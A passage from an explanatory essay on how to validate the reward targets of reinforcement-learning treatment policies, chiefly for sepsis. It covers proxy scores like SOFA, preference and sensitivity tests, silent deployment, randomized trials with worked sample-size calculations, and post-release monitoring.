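As written, the formula rewards a stable SOFA score rather than an improving one. A patient who dies with a constant SOFA score of 12 gets 1 point, while a patient who survives and whose score quickly falls from 12 to 2 gets only slightly more than 1. The developers describe the aim as detecting increases in SOFA, so they may have used a different calculation.

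Even with a better formula, the check would be circular. SOFA is itself a proxy that needs validation, because a treatment's effect on SOFA explains only part of its effect on mortality. The check can rule out a reward that is unrelated to survival, but not one that has the same faults as SOFA.

The developers then used importance sampling to compare the resulting policies on the same reward, which another language model had written. For sepsis, clinicians scored −54.5, a policy trained on survival −45.3, one trained on SOFA −13.1 and the best *medR* policy −12.4. The last two have overlapping confidence intervals. Because this reward was also constructed and did not count deaths, the policy trained on survival may still save more lives than the others. To avoid judging one constructed reward by another, researchers need independent evidence, such as patients' judgments, outcomes the reward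 leaves out, or a trial.

### Tests before anyone follows the policy

A designer can run several simple tests before the policy affects anyone's treatment. The first is to check that the score stays the same when a patient's condition is unchanged and moves when the patient gets better or worse. Researchers can have two nurses score the same stable patients and see how often they disagree. They can also compare scores just before and just after a treatment starts, when the patient's condition has hardly had time to change. SOFA would fail this comparison for norepinephrine, because starting the drug immediately adds points. A score that fails is unsafe as a reward for choosing that treatment, and even one that passes may measure something patients don't care about.

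The designer can next ask patients and clinicians to compare pairs of treatment courses, and keep these comparisons out of training. The target should usually give the higher score to the course that people prefer. The designer can't expect it to agree with people more often than they agree with one another.

The choice of pairs matters a great deal. Suppose one course is obviously better in 80% of the pairs, and the target always ranks those correctly. If it gets only 40% of the difficult pairs right, its overall accuracy is still

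0.80 × 100% + 0.20 × 40% = 88%

The designer should ask patients and clinicians to compare many pairs of outcomes that rival targets rank differently, such as a longer life with daily care and a shorter, independent one. The designer should also report the two groups' results separately, because an average would hide the problem when a target agrees with clinicians but contradicts patients. This test can rule out a target that people reject, but it cannot detect mistakes that the judges share or problems with treatments they have never seen.

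A further test is to vary the weights within a range that reasonable people might accept and see whether the recommendations change. For the patient with advanced cancer, treatments A and B tie when A's state has a utility of 0.63. If most surveyed patients put it between 0.55 and 0.70, the policy should report that the choice depends on her preferences. If the recommendation changes for 50 of 1,000 patients, doctors can discuss the choice with those 50, but if it changes for 600, the target doesn't give enough guidance to train a single policy. Many of Roggeveen and colleagues' ventilator policies fail a test like this. The test cannot detect an outcome that the target leaves out.

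Designers can also search for harmful treatment plans that score well. In a simulator, they can train one policy on the target alone and another on the target plus a bonus for harm, such as extra points for each hour of dangerously low blood pressure. If the second policy scores about as well on the target but harms many more patients, the target does not distinguish that kind of harmful care from good care.

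A random sample of plans would be much weaker evidence than a deliberate search. If reviewers find no harmful plans among 1,000 random ones, the true share is probably below 0.3%. But a trained policy does not choose plans at random, and the highest-scoring plan may be among the harmful ones the sample missed. A deliberate search covers the plans that training is likely to favor. It can show that a target is unsafe, but failing to find a harmful plan does not prove the target safe. This is particularly true if the simulator leaves out the relevant harm, and MedGym's sepsis version, for instance, does not include blood pressure.

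The designer should list outcomes that are not in the reward and estimate the policy's effect on each from past records. For a sepsis policy, these might include delirium, hearing loss, new dialysis and discharge to a nursing home. Testing 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5% level can be expected to produce about one false positive, so the designer should name the most important outcomes in advance. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, a 2026 study of a steroid policy, acknowledges gaps in both its reward and its outcome measures and presents the policy as a source of hypotheses for trials, not as a treatment rule.

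A useful check is to include an outcome that treatment cannot change, such as how ill patients were at admission. If the policy appears to improve this outcome, the method is attributing differences between patients to treatment. An estimated effect of zero doesn't prove that the other estimates are right, but any other result is a strong reason not to trust them.

### Running without acting on the advice

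A policy that passes these tests can run on live hospital data while doctors, who don't see its recommendations, treat patients as usual. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a British study designed to run the AI Clinician this way in intensive care units for about 19 months.

Running the policy silently can expose practical problems that don't show up in old records. For example, a cleaned-up dataset treats the result of a 2 p.m. blood test as available at 2 p.m., but on the ward it may arrive at 3:30, after the policy has recommended a dose. Researchers can also see how often patients fall outside the range of the training data, and ask doctors afterward which recommendations they would have refused. If doctors would have refused a large share because of harms the reward leaves out, the target should be revised.

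Silent running cannot show what would have happened if doctors had followed the advice. It also raises an ethical problem. *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, points out that some patients may be in a group whose doctors do not see potentially useful information. The problem is greatest when the tool detects something urgent. A silent study could have a rule for such cases, such as requiring researchers to tell the doctor if the data show a dangerous drug error.

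### A trial that asks patients how they are

Only a randomized trial can show with much confidence that a policy improves patients' lives. A trial that compares a policy with usual care tests the target together with the algorithm, the data and how doctors respond to the advice, so a poor result may not be due to the target. To test the target, researchers could train two policies in the same way on different targets, such as SOFA and QALYs, and randomize patients between them. A third group could receive usual care.

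The trial should measure something that matters to patients. Suppose researchers compare EQ-5D utility six months after treatment and want to detect a difference of 0.05 between two groups. If utilities have a standard deviation of 0.25, the number of patients needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25² / 0.05² ≈ 392

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided significance level of 5%, and the 0.84 from an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Halving the difference to 0.025 would quadruple the number of patients needed per group to about 1,570. If 20% of patients do not return the questionnaire, the researchers need to recruit about 490 per group to detect the original difference, and this is enough only if the missing answers would not have been systematically worse.

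In sepsis, deaths increase the number of patients a trial needs because they make utilities more variable. Suppose 30% of patients die, the trial gives them a utility of 0, and survivors average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The standard deviation across all patients is then about 0.38, and the trial needs roughly 920 patients per group. Detecting a modest fall in mortality, from 30% to 28%, would take about 8,100 per group. A trial large enough to detect a realistic effect on mortality would therefore have enough patients to compare quality of life too.

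A policy can help only when it changes what doctors do. If it agrees with them for 70% of patients, an average gain of 0.05 requires a gain of about 0.17 among the other 30%. *To squeeze or not to squeeze. The ARISE-FLUIDS trial*, from St Emlyn's, describes a trial that compared the treatments sepsis policies usually choose between. Patients with septic shock received either less fluid and earlier vasopressors, or more fluid and later vasopressors. Giving less fluid and earlier vasopressors did not increase days alive and out of the hospital by day 90. A learned policy might still help by identifying which patients benefit from each treatment, but the result gives no reason to expect a large gain from moving everyone toward one approach.

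Doctors may also learn from a policy's advice and apply it to patients in the usual-care group. Researchers can prevent this by randomizing doctors instead of patients, but the trial then needs more patients because those who share a doctor tend to have similar outcomes. With 20 patients per doctor and a correlation of 0.02 between their outcomes, it needs about 540 patients per group instead of 392.

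*Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 trial, randomized doctors in this way. The AI system gave emergency doctors feedback on whether they had followed a standard set of steps for treating sepsis. The system did not choose treatments, so it was not a learned clinical decision policy, but the trial shows why the choice of endpoint matters. According to Clinical Trials Arena, compliance was 82.9% with the feedback and 70.1% without it, while intensive care admissions and deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly. With only 301 patients, the trial could have missed a worthwhile reduction in deaths. But if the researchers had measured only compliance, readers might have assumed that patients did better.

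A successful trial shows only that a policy improved the outcomes that were measured. If EQ-5D utility is both the training target and the main endpoint, a policy that causes hearing loss can still appear better than the alternative, because EQ-5D has no question about hearing. Investigators should also record the outcomes that the target leaves out and ask survivors directly about their lives.

### Which policies have reached patients?

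Of the 50 studies in Frost and colleagues' review, three had tested a policy prospectively on people. In the most relevant, a 2023 study, 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes received insulin doses recommended by a policy, and their average blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from being in the hospital. Because the endpoint was close to the quantity the policy had learned to control, the trial tested whether the policy could reach its target but did not validate the target itself.

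In another 2023 study, a policy adjusted deep brain stimulation for four patients with Parkinson's disease. It used less energy than constant stimulation and controlled symptoms about as well. The researchers measured slowness and tremor and also asked the patients for their own ratings, a strength in such a small study. The third study is a 2026 pilot of a digital therapy for incontinence after prostate surgery, designed mainly to test feasibility.

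The list is incomplete because the review covers only offline learning. The most informative trial of a policy that kept learning from new patients may be one that John Piette and colleagues published in 2022. They randomized 278 people with chronic back pain to weekly 45-minute telephone sessions of cognitive behavioral therapy, or to a program in which a learned policy chose the type of contact each week: a long call, a 15-minute call or a recorded message. The policy based its choice on what patients reported about their walking and how much pain interfered with their lives. The main endpoint was patient-reported disability. The policy's group did at least about as well after three months, and after six months 37% had improved by a meaningful amount, compared with 19% in the other group. The program also used less than half as much therapist time.

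This trial is encouraging because both the information that guided the policy and the endpoint came from patients. It is less relevant to a policy that chooses drugs in intensive care, where patients cannot report how they feel and a bad choice can kill within hours.

A larger insulin trial used a conventional endpoint, the share of time patients spent in the target blood sugar range. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (2025), Ying and colleagues compared an AI system with senior doctors in hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, patients in the AI group were in range 76.4% of the time, against 73.6% in the doctors' group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to 8.0 percentage points, so the system met the trial's standard for being no worse than the doctors but was not clearly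 better. The two groups had similar rates of adverse events. Good blood sugar control during a hospital stay is useful, but the result does not show whether patients felt better or had fewer complications later.

Intensive care policies appear to be further behind. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study* describes the next planned study of the AI Clinician, which would show the system's recommendations to doctors in four British intensive care units. The pilot aims to recruit 64 patients and test whether the system is practical, in preparation for a large randomized trial of outcomes. In May 2026, almost eight years after Komorowski and colleagues published the policy, the registry still listed the pilot as not yet recruiting.

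### After release

Hospitals sometimes adopt prediction tools before anyone has tested them independently. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review, gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used warning system. Independent researchers found that it detected only 33% of sepsis cases and that only 12% of its alerts were correct. Doctors can ignore a false alert, but a bad treatment recommendation may be harder to recognize, especially if it is close to what they would have done.

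A single hospital may take years to notice a moderate harm. Suppose a policy raises the share of septic patients who need dialysis from 10% to 13%. Researchers would need about 1,770 patients from before the policy and the same number from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A hospital that treats 40 such patients a month would need almost four years to collect the second group. Fifty hospitals of that size could collect it in about a month if they pooled their data.

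Comparing patients from before and after the policy's release has another weakness, because other treatments may also have changed. Hospitals could address this by keeping a small, randomly chosen group of patients on usual care for as long as doctors remain uncertain whether the policy or usual care is better. These patients would also provide data on treatments the policy no longer chooses. Without them, new records would increasingly reflect the policy's decisions, making it harder to discover that another treatment works better.

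When a score is revised, as SOFA was in 2025 and the UK's EQ-5D values were in 2026, the designer should compare the retrained policy with the old one before using it. Both policies can first run silently on the same recent patients. If their recommendations differ for 300 of 2,000 patients, clinicians can look through those 300 cases for a pattern, such as more sedation or fewer vasopressors. The designer can then repeat the comparisons with patients' judgments and the search for harmful plans. If the new policy changes treatment for many patients, evidence from the old policy's trial no longer covers it, and it may need its own trial.
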